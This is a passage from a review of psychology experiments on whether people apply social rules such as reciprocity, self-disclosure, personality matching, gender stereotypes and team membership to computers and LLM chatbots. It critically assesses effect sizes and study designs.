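Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people would spend time on tedious work for a computer that had helped them. They gave 76 people two seemingly unrelated tasks. In the first, a computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed, and returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, the participant could help a computer build a colour palette that matched human vision, by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they liked. Half of the participants did the second task on the computer that had run the search, and half on an identical one.

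After good help, people who stayed at the computer that had helped them completed an average of 11.0 comparisons, almost twice the 5.9 completed by those who worked on a different one. They also spent longer on the task (104 seconds instead of 60) and reported a better mood. The pattern partly reversed after poor help. People who stayed at the unhelpful computer made more mistakes and felt worse than those who moved to another, which Fogg and Nass interpreted as retaliation.

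The size of the effect is hard to establish from the published statistics. The t value printed for the number of comparisons is 14.60. With 19 people in each group, that would mean a d of about 4.7, which is far larger than is usual in psychology, and the report gives no standard deviations to check it against. The table may show squared t values, which would fit most of the printed significance levels better. The d would then be about 1.2, which is still very large.

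The finding about quality is also doubtful. Fogg and Nass measured quality by the number of correct answers, which averaged 4.47 for the helpful participants and 3.19 for the others, and concluded that people who returned a favour made fewer mistakes. But people who complete more comparisons will usually get more of them right. If the scores cover all the comparisons, the helpful participants got about 41% right and the others about 54%.

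The design deals well with the simplest explanation based on mood. Everyone in the main comparison had received the same good help, so general gratitude or cheerfulness should have benefited either computer. Moving to another machine might have been a nuisance, but that should have reduced effort after poor help as well. The design deals less well with satisfaction with a useful tool. People whose computer has just run an excellent search may expect its next program to be worthwhile, and people whose computer has just failed may expect to waste their time. Like a debt, these expectations are tied to a particular machine, so they predict the same pattern. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep people at the computer that had helped them but tell half of them that their work would benefit another machine. That should weaken a sense of obligation but not confidence in the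 tool.

Culture may also affect who or what people return a favour to. In later experiments in Japan, people returned a favour to a second computer only if it was the same brand as the one that had helped them. As with politeness, it is unclear what users would treat as the same partner after a chatbot has helped them.

Recent studies of people helping chatbots have mostly left this question aside and examined which chatbot features make people sympathetic. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, had 244 people label twenty images with a chatbot's help. A label counted as a success only if both the person and the chatbot were right. The chatbot suggested the correct label for the first twelve images and a wrong one for the remaining eight. Then it apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to do better. Versions of the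 chatbot differed in whether they had a human or chatbot identity, how much emotion they expressed, and whether they used non-verbal signals.

All three humanlike features led participants to offer the chatbot more emotional support. A human identity and emotional language also made them say they were more willing to help it with tasks, whereas the Stanford participants actually did the work. Greater empathy with the chatbot statistically explained part of the effect of these two features. When Li and colleagues asked for their reasons, participants mentioned sympathy for the chatbot's situation and its resemblance to a person, while the Stanford participants had denied any such motive.

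Every version of the chatbot gave the same twelve good answers and eight bad ones, so the experiment could not test reciprocity, meaning whether people help a chatbot more because it has helped them. If anything, a run of eight failures resembles the condition in which Fogg and Nass reported retaliation. The chatbot also followed a script when it apologised. Participants' kindness supports occurrence, but a humanlike partner in difficulty prompted it, whereas the colour-palette computer had neither a human identity nor feelings to express.

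### Confiding in a machine that confides first

People tend to match the intimacy of what others tell them. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) tested whether they also do this when a computer interviews them about themselves. Before some questions, the computer gave a loosely related fact about itself. For example, it said that it seldom reaches its potential because most users never need its full speed, then asked about the participant's biggest disappointment in life. People gave more intimate answers when the computer disclosed something first than when it simply asked.

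The computer's remarks were accurate and did not claim feelings, so the result is hard to attribute to a mistaken belief that the machine was suffering. But a remark about unfulfilled potential also shows people how they might approach a difficult question, and it suggests that they should give more than a word or two. A printed questionnaire with a sample answer might have a similar effect. A useful control would therefore be an equally long and equally personal introduction that is not presented as the computer's disclosure about itself.

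*I Hear You, I Feel You* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020) is the closest follow-up with a chatbot, and was published shortly before LLM assistants came into general use. For three weeks, 47 people chatted with one of three versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they disclosed about themselves. The version that disclosed the most drew deeper disclosures from its users. This conceptually replicates Moon's result, and because the effect lasted all three weeks, novelty is a less likely explanation. However, each group had only about sixteen people. The chatbot also disclosed human-like experiences and feelings, so the study could not show whether plain facts about a machine would still be enough.

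Experiments with LLMs have not directly tested whether people reveal more about themselves after a chatbot discloses something first. In the live chat run by Cheng and colleagues, participants were paid to describe real conflicts to a chatbot that was not set up to confide anything in return. Their behaviour still shows that people can tell a machine about personal matters without receiving a disclosure first. The emotional chatbot used by Li and colleagues did express feelings first, and people comforted it, which is a social response but reveals little about the person offering it. Other studies have people exchange personal answers with a partner labelled human or AI, but they measure how close people feel afterwards, not how much they reveal.

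The social rule of reciprocity predicts that the same user will reveal more to the same chatbot when it has revealed something first. A high level of disclosure is not enough to show this, since people may confide in a chatbot because it is not a person. Cheng and colleagues cite findings that people are more willing to discuss certain topics with AI than with other people, and one plausible reason is that a machine will not gossip or think less of them.

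That prediction is hard to test with an LLM that talks freely, because changing its opening remark also changes its later replies. If a user gives a fuller answer, the model can ask a better follow-up question, which may draw out still more. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the questions and varying only the disclosure before each one. They would also have to decide what an LLM can truthfully disclose. Moon's computer could describe its processor, but a chatbot that recalls a painful childhood is making it up. Users who realise this may respond as they would to a character in a story.

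## Personality, gender and team membership

People tend to get on with those whose temperament resembles their own, expect women and men to know about different subjects, and give more weight to a teammate's opinion than to an outsider's. The Stanford group claimed that people treat computers the same way, even when only the wording of a message, the sound of a voice or a line in the instructions indicates the computer's personality, gender or team.

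It is hard to test whether people apply social categories to machines because a category usually comes with other differences. An extroverted chatbot may also be more pleasant to talk to, a partner's stated gender may hint at how it will play a game, and a teammate may receive the same grade as the user. People could respond to any of these without regarding the machine as an extrovert, a woman or a teammate.

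### Dominant and submissive computers

In their 1995 experiment, Nass and colleagues assigned both dominant and submissive people to either the dominant or the submissive computer, so a general preference for one computer could not explain an effect of matching. Participants noticed the difference in style but rated the two computers about equally friendly and competent overall. People whose computer matched their own style rated it more competent than mismatched people rated theirs, and they were more satisfied with the session and with their own performance. If the groups were equal in size, the published statistics imply a d of about 1.0 for competence, 0.7 for satisfaction with the session and 0.9 for satisfaction with their own performance.

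The experiment shows that the match mattered, but not that people saw the computer as having a personality. Someone who likes blunt instructions may also prefer a blunt manual, without thinking the manual has a personality. The personality test that the researchers cite is also an odd choice, since it comes from Sandra Bem's 1974 work on how far people describe themselves in traditionally masculine or feminine terms. The "dominant" and "submissive" participants may therefore have differed in more than dominance.

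The thesis is also hard to test because opposite results can both seem to support it. Dregger, Petz and colleagues noted in *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) that there is evidence that people prefer machines with personalities similar to their own, and also that they prefer complementary ones. Isbister and Nass proposed the second pattern in 2000. If either pattern counts as people applying a human rule, almost any link between a user's personality and a computer's will seem to confirm the thesis. A fair test has to specify the pattern in advance. The 1995 finding would fail such a test if, in a large experiment, dominant people favoured the dominant computer no more than submissive people did.

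*The similarity-attraction paradigm in persuasive technology* reports an online experiment close to this test. Participants received automated persuasive messages in a dominant or a submissive style. As in 1995, they rated the system more favourably when its style resembled their own, but this resemblance did not make the messages more persuasive. The dominant system was more persuasive overall, even though people liked it less.

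### LLMs that imitate their users

An experimenter can give an LLM a personality by describing it in the instructions the model receives before a conversation. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with OpenAI's models, reported in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. Each participant had a text conversation with each of two versions of a chatbot, and knew that both were AI. They then rated six statements about each chatbot, such as "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that we are similar". The average rating gave an affiliation score from −2 to +2.

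| Experiment | Model and personas | People analysed | Average affiliation | Evidence of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | GPT-4, anxious or calm | 89 | Anxious −0.20, calm 0.61 | More anxious people felt closer to the anxious chatbot (correlation 0.30), but anxiety did not predict closeness to the calm one (−0.10) |
| 2 (2024) | GPT-4, extroverted or introverted | 97 | Extroverted 0.55, introverted 0.36; not a significant difference | More extroverted people felt closer to the extroverted chatbot (0.28), but extroversion did not predict closeness to the introverted one (0.02) |
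| 3 (2025) | GPT-4.1, the participant's own personality or its opposite | 100 | Higher for the participant's own personality | d = 0.57 (0.36 to 0.78) |

In the first experiment, participants as a whole clearly preferred the calm chatbot. Anxious people felt closer to the anxious chatbot than other people did, but this correlation does not show that they preferred it to the calm one. In the second experiment, matching appeared only with the extroverted chatbot. If people like chatbots that resemble them, introverts should also have felt closer to the introverted chatbot than extroverts did, but there was no sign of this.

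The third experiment is the strongest of the three. Castiello and colleagues preregistered it, publicly recording their prediction and analysis plan beforehand. Participants first completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One chatbot received the participant's profile, and the other the same profile with every score reversed. About 64% of participants felt closer to the chatbot with their own profile, and the preference was larger when the two profiles were further apart. Everyone met both chatbots, so the d of 0.57 is the average preference divided by the spread of individual preferences. It is not directly comparable with a d from two separate groups.

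Castiello and colleagues also had GPT-4 classify each message as positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the third experiment, participants sent the chatbot that mirrored them fewer negative messages (d = 0.51), fewer mixed ones (0.29) and more positive ones (0.28). In the first experiment, participants wrote more positively and less negatively to the calm chatbot than to the anxious one, however anxious they were. More anxious participants had a larger increase in negative messages with the anxious chatbot. In the second experiment, the tone of participants' messages did not differ significantly between the two chatbots.

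The researchers treated the tone of participants' messages as an implicit sign of affiliation, but the chatbots' messages also differed in tone. The mirroring chatbot wrote many more positive messages than its opposite (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones (d = 0.74). People tend to answer a cheerful message cheerfully, so the participants' tone may just reflect the messages they were replying to.

This difference in tone also weakens the main result. Most people probably describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a chatbot with the reversed profile will usually be disagreeable. Participants may therefore have preferred the mirroring chatbot because it was nicer, rather than because it resembled them. Disagreeable people should prefer the disagreeable chatbot that mirrors them if similarity matters, but the agreeable one if pleasantness matters. In an exploratory analysis, the preference for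 the mirroring chatbot grew with the participant's agreeableness, as would be expected if pleasantness matters.

The second experiment avoids this problem because everyone met the same two chatbots. The link between extroversion and preferring the extroverted chatbot was weak (correlation 0.21, p = 0.035), and the researchers had not preregistered the test. The link also came mainly from the statements about feeling similar or different, and a participant could correctly notice that a chatbot talked as they did without liking it more. In the third experiment, however, participants were also more willing to chat again with the chatbot that mirrored them.

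Castiello and colleagues told participants that the goal was to find out whether they would get along with the AI "if it were a real person", which complicates all of these results. They described the procedure of the third experiment as identical apart from the order of the questionnaires. They concluded that participants responded as if the AI had a psychology they could compare with their own, but the instructions had more or less asked participants to imagine this. Someone could answer the same way about a character in a novel, so the results fit the pretence account, in which people knowingly play along, as well as they fit a mindless response.

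A stronger experiment would give each participant two chatbots, one based on their own profile and one based on another participant's. Each chatbot would then talk with one person it resembled and one it did not, so differences in general likeability would cancel out. The researchers could also leave out the "real person" instruction for half the participants to see whether the preference persisted.

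An LLM's personality can have a large effect on how likeable people find it. In *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (Kroczek, May and colleagues, 2024), 46 people talked in virtual reality with an LLM that spoke through an animated man. The character was extraverted for half of them and introverted for the other half. On a 100-point scale, the extraverted version averaged 58 for likeability and the introverted one 41, a d of about 1.4. People also spoke more to the extraverted version, but they did not feel significantly closer to him or ask him for help more often in a quiz.

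Kroczek and colleagues measured the participants' own personalities but did not analyse them, so their experiment did not test matching. If most participants happened to share the preferred persona's traits, a general preference for that persona could look like matching. The extraverted Moritz also gave longer answers than the introverted one, averaging 24 words to 15, and had instructions to ask interested follow-up questions. People may have liked the conversation more because the chatbot said more. In the second experiment by Castiello and colleagues, both chatbots had instructions to write two or three sentences and show interest in the user, which may be why neither was clearly more popular.

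Users also may not see a chatbot's extraversion as a trait at all. Across three experiments with 395 people, Dregger and colleagues found that extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension in ratings of chatbots, while agreeableness and conscientiousness partly did. People may judge a chatbot's character using different categories from those they use for each other.

None of these experiments repeated the 1995 procedure with an LLM. That would require a dominant and a submissive chatbot that gave the same information, and enough participants of both types to test whether their preferences differed.

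### Voices and gender

Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether 40 participants would apply three stereotypes about men and women to computers with voice output. They made the voice the only cue to gender and did not mislead participants about where it came from. The responses fitted all three stereotypes. For example, participants who heard a female voice thought the computer taught love and relationships more effectively, while those who heard a male voice thought it taught technical subjects more effectively.

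In his book *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, Nass recalled that participants called it ludicrous to assign a gender to a computer and that all of them denied holding gender stereotypes. These denials are even weaker evidence that the response was unconscious than those in the politeness experiment, because people have an obvious reason not to admit to stereotyping.

The finding would fail to replicate if an experiment large enough to detect a modest effect showed that the sex of the voice made no difference to which topics people thought the computer taught well. Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, ran a conceptual replication of this kind. Eighty-five students at an American university heard an app called TutorBot present ten facts about love and relationships and ten about computers and technology, with a synthetic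 male voice for one topic and a synthetic female voice for the other. The students then rated the tutor's competence, knowledge, helpfulness and likeability.

The voice's gender had no significant effect on any of the ratings, whichever topic it taught. But this is weak evidence that the stereotype has disappeared. Each student heard only one pairing of voices and topics, so the test in effect compared students who heard the stereotypical pairing with students who heard the reverse. With about 42 people in each group, it had roughly a 60% chance of detecting a medium effect. All four ratings differed in the direction the stereotype predicts, and the difference in helpfulness was fairly close to significant (p = 0.08).

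The same students did respond to accent, rating tutors with a Castilian Spanish accent as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than tutors with an American accent. They remembered the facts roughly as well with either accent. Jones and Zellou concluded that people extend social bias against non-native speakers to machines. But the students may also have been judging the software. An app that pronounces English unusually may seem badly made, whereas a human teacher's accent is little indication of how well they know their subject.

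A voice may fail to trigger a stereotype if people don't assign the machine a gender. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants*, cited research in which some people regarded assistants with female voices as neutral or as something different. A replication should therefore ask participants, after the main ratings, what gender, if any, they thought the machine had.

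### Gender without a voice

Pictures and labels can suggest gender too. In *Social Presence in Web Surveys*, Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger (2001) had 3,047 people complete an online questionnaire that showed a picture of a male researcher, a picture of a female researcher or the study's logo. People often adjust their answers to suit a human interviewer, so the researchers expected more feminist answers with the woman's picture and fewer with the man's. On a scale from 8 to 24, the averages were 18.19 with the woman, 18.09 with the logo and 17.77 with the man. The difference between the woman and the man was statistically significant but tiny (d of about 0.12).

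The pictures and a more conversational style made almost no difference to what people admitted about drugs, drinking and other sensitive subjects. Tourangeau and colleagues suggested that laboratory participants may look for clues about what an experiment is testing, whereas people filling in a survey don't know they are in an experiment. But their study tested stereotyping only indirectly. The pictures showed real researchers, who introduced themselves by name, so any deference may have been to them rather than to the computer. Tourangeau and colleagues also noted that a woman's picture might simply bring women to mind.

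Gender had a much larger effect in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024), where participants were told each partner's gender. In the study, 402 people in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if neither did, but a player who defected against a cooperating partner earned 100. Participants played one round with each of eight partners, labelled on screen as human or AI and as one of four genders, and also predicted each partner's choice. Every partner's move was random, and no LLM was involved.

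The table gives the share of participants who cooperated with each kind of partner.

| Partner's stated gender | Supposedly human | Supposedly AI |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| None | 49.0% | 48.5% |

People cooperated more with partners labelled female than with partners labelled male, whether the partner was supposedly human or AI. With human and AI partners combined, 82% of those who defected against a male partner expected him to defect too, while 49% of those who defected against a female partner expected her to cooperate and took advantage of it. This exploitation was most common against AI partners labelled female.

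These results support occurrence, but equivalence is less clear. The gap between female and male partners was 23 percentage points for humans and 15 for AI. If the choices are treated as independent, the eight-point difference between the gaps has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so gender may matter less for AI partners, or the difference may be due to chance.

The results are also weak evidence about whether people respond to gender automatically, because participants had a reason to consider the label. Bazazi and colleagues told them that the bots had learned the game by watching humans and playing each other, and had then identified with a gender based on that experience. Given that explanation, a bot that identified as female might well play as women do. Participants who expected it to cooperate could have been reasoning deliberately about the bot from a stereotype about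 women. The labels also appeared in eight consecutive rounds, which made gender hard to ignore, whereas in the 1997 experiment it was only a feature of the voice.

Researchers could test gender stereotyping with an LLM by having the same written answers read aloud in different voices. Asking the model to play a man or a woman would be a poorer test, because it might change the answers as well as how people judge them.

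### Computers as teammates

Psychologists can make people feel part of a team by giving them a shared label, such as a team name, or a shared outcome, such as a reward that depends on the whole group. In 1996, Nass and colleagues tried both methods on people working with a computer. Their 56 participants did the desert-survival task that Shechtman and Horowitz also used, ranking the items before and after exchanging information with the computer.

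The researchers told half of the participants that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were each a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently, they told half of all participants that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that their evaluation would depend only on their own work. The computer presented the same information to everyone.

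Expecting a shared evaluation affected every measure. People who expected one felt more like part of a team, saw themselves as more similar to the computer and more cooperative, and thought its information was better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's (d of about 0.9). That change in behaviour is the most convincing result because some of the questionnaire measures overlapped. For example, two of the three questions about cooperation also counted towards openness to influence.

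The team name had no significant effect on any measure. Nass and colleagues argued that the sample was large enough to detect an effect, because the test statistics for the name were all below 1. But with 28 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium effect, and a test statistic below 1 does not rule out such an effect.

If the team name really made no difference, the experiment matches human teams less closely than its conclusion suggests. Nass and colleagues described a 1990 experiment by Wilder in which badges and a sign with the team's name were enough to make people more receptive to messages from supposed teammates. They suggested that a name might not have this effect between people either if they knew their results were separate, but they did not test this.

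The failure of the team name also matters for the claim about social categories, because the name only puts someone in a category, whereas a shared evaluation gives them a stake in the result. A person who expects to receive the same grade as a computer has a practical reason to listen to it, and may assume that the researchers think well of its advice. Such a person could therefore follow its suggestions more closely without thinking of it as a teammate in any social sense.

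The clearest failure to replicate would be to find that people who shared an evaluation with the computer moved no closer to its rankings than people evaluated separately. Johnson and Gardner returned to team formation in 2007 and reported further evidence that the response depends on experience with computers, as in the earlier flattery experiment. Of the chatbot experiments described earlier, Li and colleagues' image-labelling task came closest to creating a team, because success depended on both partners. But this was true for every participant, so the experiment could not measure the effect of sharing an outcome.

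An LLM version would need to vary whether the participant and the chatbot share an outcome, while keeping the chatbot's suggestions the same. Telling some participants that their partner was human would test whether people respond to a chatbot as they would to a person. Another group could receive a team name but be evaluated separately. It would also help if some of the suggestions were wrong. Listening more to a teammate is useful when the teammate is right, but the 1996 experiment measured only how far people moved towards the computer's rankings, not whether their own rankings improved.

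## AI partners compared with human partners

Most of the experiments described so far could not test whether people treat machines and humans the same way, because every participant worked with a machine. The cleanest test changes only the partner label, what experimenters tell participants about their partner. Any difference in their responses must then come from what they believe about the partner.

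### Changing only the label

In the desert-survival experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz, students made about four times as many remarks that had to do with the relationship when they thought their partner was another student as when they thought it was a program. Two coders who did not know what each student believed read the transcripts and guessed it correctly in 79% of cases.

The students rated the supposed program as expert as the supposed human, and found the bossy script about equally bossy under either label. They noticed the same social cue in both cases but responded socially only when they thought it came from a person. Students with assertive personalities reacted most strongly, averaging nearly three hostile remarks to a bossy partner they thought was human, while most other groups averaged fewer than one.

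But the label also changed the situation. The supposed human was a stranger who had just sat back to back with the student in the same room, who could take offence at an insult, and whom the student might meet again after the session. The experiment therefore measured the effect of believing that the partner is a real person in that situation, not only the effect of believing that the partner has a mind.

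Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, used speech instead of text. Forty students went through a mock job interview in which a recorded voice asked ten questions, such as how they had adjusted to their first year of college. The researchers had filtered the recording so that it could pass for a person on a poor internet connection or for a speech program. They told half the students that the interviewer was a person and the other half that it was a program. A hidden camera filmed the students. Afterwards the interviewer told them whether they had got the job, a result that did not depend on their answers.

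Students smiled during 13% of the questions when they were supposedly talking to a person and during 8% when supposedly talking to a computer (d of about 0.7). They also kept talking after a pause, as people do to avoid an awkward silence, during 47% of the questions for the "person" and 28% for the "computer" (d of about 0.9). But they rated the two interviewers about equally likeable and competent, and the label made no significant difference to the emotions they reported. Aharoni and Fridlund concluded that the smiles were messages to a listener rather than signs of happiness.

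The evidence is weaker than those effect sizes suggest. The coders looked for seven kinds of behaviour, but the researchers could analyse only smiles and silence-filling. They dropped embarrassment because the coders disagreed about it, and the rest, including politeness, because the scores were too skewed. Only about a third of the "human" group believed the interviewer was human, whereas 90% of the "computer" group believed what they had heard. Such doubts would normally shrink a difference between groups, so they don't explain the one that appeared. The equal ratings are weak evidence of no difference, because the tests had less than a 30% chance of detecting one.

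In both experiments, the label affected how people behaved towards their partner more than what they thought of it. This weakens the case for equivalence, because the thesis is about behaviour such as compliments, commands and smiles.

### Pooling 146 studies

A meta-analysis can give a more precise answer by statistically combining the results of many studies. One by Fox and colleagues (2015) found that virtual figures had more social influence when controlled by a person (avatars) than by a computer (agents). But Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* that this analysis merged perceptions, emotions, task performance and physiological reactions into a single measure. A single average can't show whether people treat machines like humans in some ways and not in others.

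Zhou and colleagues analysed 23 kinds of response separately. They looked for experiments in which adults interacted with one partner, either a human or a machine. Both kinds of partner had to have the same role and perform equally well, and could differ only in voice and appearance. From 11,456 records, they found 146 studies they could combine, which contained 468 effect sizes. The machines included robots, virtual characters and chatbots.

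The table gives the main results. A negative g means people showed less of the response to a machine than to a human. The last column shows how much of the variation between results exceeds what chance would produce.

| Response | Studies | g (95% interval) | Variation beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing | 9 | −0.65 (−0.82 to −0.48) | 22% |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | 8 | −0.38 (−0.48 to −0.27) | 0% |
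| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally (agency) | 11 | −0.71 (−1.16 to −0.25) | 95% |
| Holding the partner responsible | 12 | −0.51 (−0.72 to −0.30) | 82% |
| Rating the partner as competent | 23 | −0.46 (−0.61 to −0.30) | 78% |
| Rating the partner as likeable | 28 | −0.35 (−0.54 to −0.16) | 88% |
| Trust that people report | 25 | −0.11 (−0.23 to 0.01) | 77% |
| Trust shown in behaviour | 18 | −0.02 (−0.16 to 0.12) | 61% |
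| Social alignment, such as synchrony | 22 | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) | 33% |
| Self-disclosure | 9 | 0.03 (−0.16 to 0.21) | 45% |

The difference in prosocial behaviour is substantial (g = −0.65). If generosity follows a bell curve, the average person with a machine partner is less generous than about three-quarters of people with a human partner. The results for prosocial behaviour and moral engagement were consistent across studies, so they probably don't depend on one unusual task or robot.

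The results near zero are also informative because their intervals are narrow. For trust shown in behaviour, such as when people take a risk that benefits them only if their partner cooperates, the interval rules out an average difference as large as 0.2 in either direction. Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on behavioural trust were about 13 times more likely if there was no average difference than if there was one. For self-reported trust, the ratio was only about 3 to 1, so people may still report slightly less trust in machines.

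An average of zero does not mean that every study found no difference. Results for behavioural trust varied more than chance would explain, so people may have trusted machines more in some settings and less in others. Social alignment varied less. It covers several ways in which people adapt to a partner, including falling into step with its movements, adjusting their distance from it and taking its advice. (Whether people follow an AI system's advice when it is wrong is a separate question.)

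Some of the gaps in how people rated their partners come from the robots' appearance. When the human and machine partners looked the same, the difference in likeability shrank to −0.06 and the difference in competence to −0.17, neither of them significant. That agrees with the two experiments above, in which changing only the label left ratings about the same. The gap in agency was also smaller when people communicated through a computer (−0.37, not significant) than when they met their partner face to face (−1.25). The overall figure of −0.71 may therefore exaggerate how differently people regard a chatbot and a person they know only by text.

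People also rated the interaction as more satisfying when they competed against a machine rather than a person (g = 0.49), but not when they cooperated. Perhaps losing to a program is less humiliating, or beating one is less awkward. A social response to a machine can differ from the response to a person without being weaker.

Zhou and colleagues found no participant characteristic, such as age, sex or continent, that reliably changed the results. This is weak evidence that the results apply to all people, because the samples came mostly from rich Western countries, with some from East Asia, and the analysis did not include experience with technology.

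The studies in the meta-analysis appeared between 2003 and 2024, and most used rule-based programs, older machine learning or a hidden human operator. None of the generative AI experiments found in the search met the inclusion criteria. The meta-analysis therefore describes how people treated machines before LLM chatbots, usually in a single session.

### Imagined partners and live ones

In some of these studies, participants only read a short description, such as one of a robot or a human employee serving a customer, and imagined themselves in the scene. Zhou and colleagues grouped ratings of rapport, empathy, responsiveness and concern for a customer's needs as relational qualities. On these qualities, people rated machines much lower than humans in the five studies with imagined partners (g = −0.71), but about the same in the twelve with live partners (g = 0.08, with an interval from −0.06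 to 0.23).

People who imagine talking to a machine probably rate it poorly because they have little to go on except the label. If asked whether a robot receptionist would be warm, they can only rely on their general idea of robots. Someone who has just talked to the robot can judge its behaviour, which these studies deliberately matched to the human's. The poor ratings of imagined machines would then reflect low expectations, which a competent partner can overcome.

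The gap between imagined and live partners may have another explanation, because the researchers compared separate sets of studies rather than randomly assigning people to imagine or interact. The largest deficit, −0.87, was for concern for customers' needs, which only three studies measured. If those studies were among the five with imagined partners, what people were asked about might explain part of the gap. Similarly, people held imagined machines less responsible than imagined humans (−0.63), while the difference for live partners was −0.19 and not significant, although only three studies tested it. All the studies with imagined partners ran online and all those with live partners ran in a laboratory, so the setting could also explain the difference.

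This gives LLM researchers a reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how they would feel about an AI doctor or friend. The answers may reflect AI's reputation more than how people would respond after ten minutes of conversation.

### When a person bears the consequences

The lower generosity towards machines may have little to do with social rules. In the dictator game, which several of these studies may have used in some form, one player receives money and decides how much to give to the other. A program has no use for money, so keeping it may just be sensible.

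Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. In their main experiment, 2,905 participants recruited online in the United Kingdom played five two-player games for money. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one of the players, but that player was still a real participant who kept the winnings and bore the losses, so anyone who was mean to ChatGPT was taking money from a person.

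About 1,900 of the participants made each decision twice, once for the case where the other player decided personally and once for the case where ChatGPT decided on that player's behalf.

| Decision | Other player decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: hand over money in the hope of a return | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | 56% | 49% |
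| Stag Hunt: cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Ultimatum game: amount offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Coordination game: pick the most popular option | 69% | 60% |

All of these differences were statistically significant but small. The largest, in the decision to trust, corresponds to a d of roughly 0.26.

Not all of these results show that people were less kind to ChatGPT. In the coordination game, both players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five. Participants who chose a less popular planet may just have been unsure which one ChatGPT would name. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Participants who offered ChatGPT less may have been betting that a program would accept less, and ChatGPT did accept lower offers than people did.

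The amounts people returned in the trust game are more informative, because by then they had nothing left to predict about the other player's decision. One player could send 2 units, which the experimenters tripled, and the other then decided how much of the 6 to send back. People returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them on another player's behalf, even though that player was a human who received the money. They may have felt that they owed the person less because the person had not chosen to trust them. In a questionnaire, participants also reported caring less about equality when the AI decided for the other player.

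Resentment of people who leave their decisions to a machine cannot fully explain these reactions. In one version of the experiment, ChatGPT took over at random, so the other player was not to blame, yet participants' choices still lowered the payoffs. Nearly half of the participants had used ChatGPT before, but this did not significantly reduce the effect.

When participants did not know whether they were dealing with a person or ChatGPT, they behaved much as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Players did delegate 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when they could do so secretly. People seem to hold back only when their partner is clearly labelled as an AI.

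Dvorak and colleagues did not match ChatGPT's performance to that of the human players, as the studies in the meta-analysis had to do. This may explain why they found a 12-point fall in trust when the meta-analysis found equal trust in machines and humans on average. Participants also received no feedback between games, so they could act only on their expectations, and they rated the AI as somewhat less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. They were right about the trust game, where ChatGPT seldom proved trustworthy, but wrong about the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, where it always cooperated.

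People may therefore trust a machine as much as a person when they have reason to expect it to behave equally well, and less when they have to guess. The design probably also made the difference larger, since each participant made decisions for both kinds of partner and could easily see what the researchers were comparing. This explanation of the differing results is plausible but untested, because no experiment has yet varied these features one at a time.

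### Promises to a machine

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages with that partner before each choice. In the main version, participants knew whether their partners were humans or machines. The researchers gave each LLM agent one of three characters: selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common one and sometimes broke its word.

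People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, though the published statistics imply 144 people per group, so a real difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation is still possible. People cooperated less with selfish agents. They also cooperated less with cooperative agents (d of about 0.5), even though these agents always kept their promises. Many people apparently thought they could exploit a partner that would never retaliate.

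The equal cooperation rates do not show that people treated agents and humans alike. People agreed to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other humans, but then broke more of those agreements, even though they rated the fair agents as considerably more trustworthy than human players. Someone can thus trust a machine to keep its promise and still feel less bound by their own. This fits the meta-analysis, where trust in machines held up while guilt and other signs of moral engagement fell.

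### Closeness to a partner labelled AI

Economic games are a poor way to study warmth. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) studied it more directly in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They varied whether a human or an AI wrote the partner's replies and, separately, whether the partner was labelled as human or AI. The 492 participants, all students in Germany, completed a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Participants answered eight questions and read their partner's answer to each. They then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost merged.

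The researchers first told everyone that the partner was human. After personal questions, for example about a treasured memory, participants felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the real humans (3.85; d ≈ 0.36). After small talk, they felt closer to the humans (4.33) than to the AI (3.82), but that difference was not significant. The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The researchers did not control how often partners used them, so they can't be sure that the words caused the closeness.

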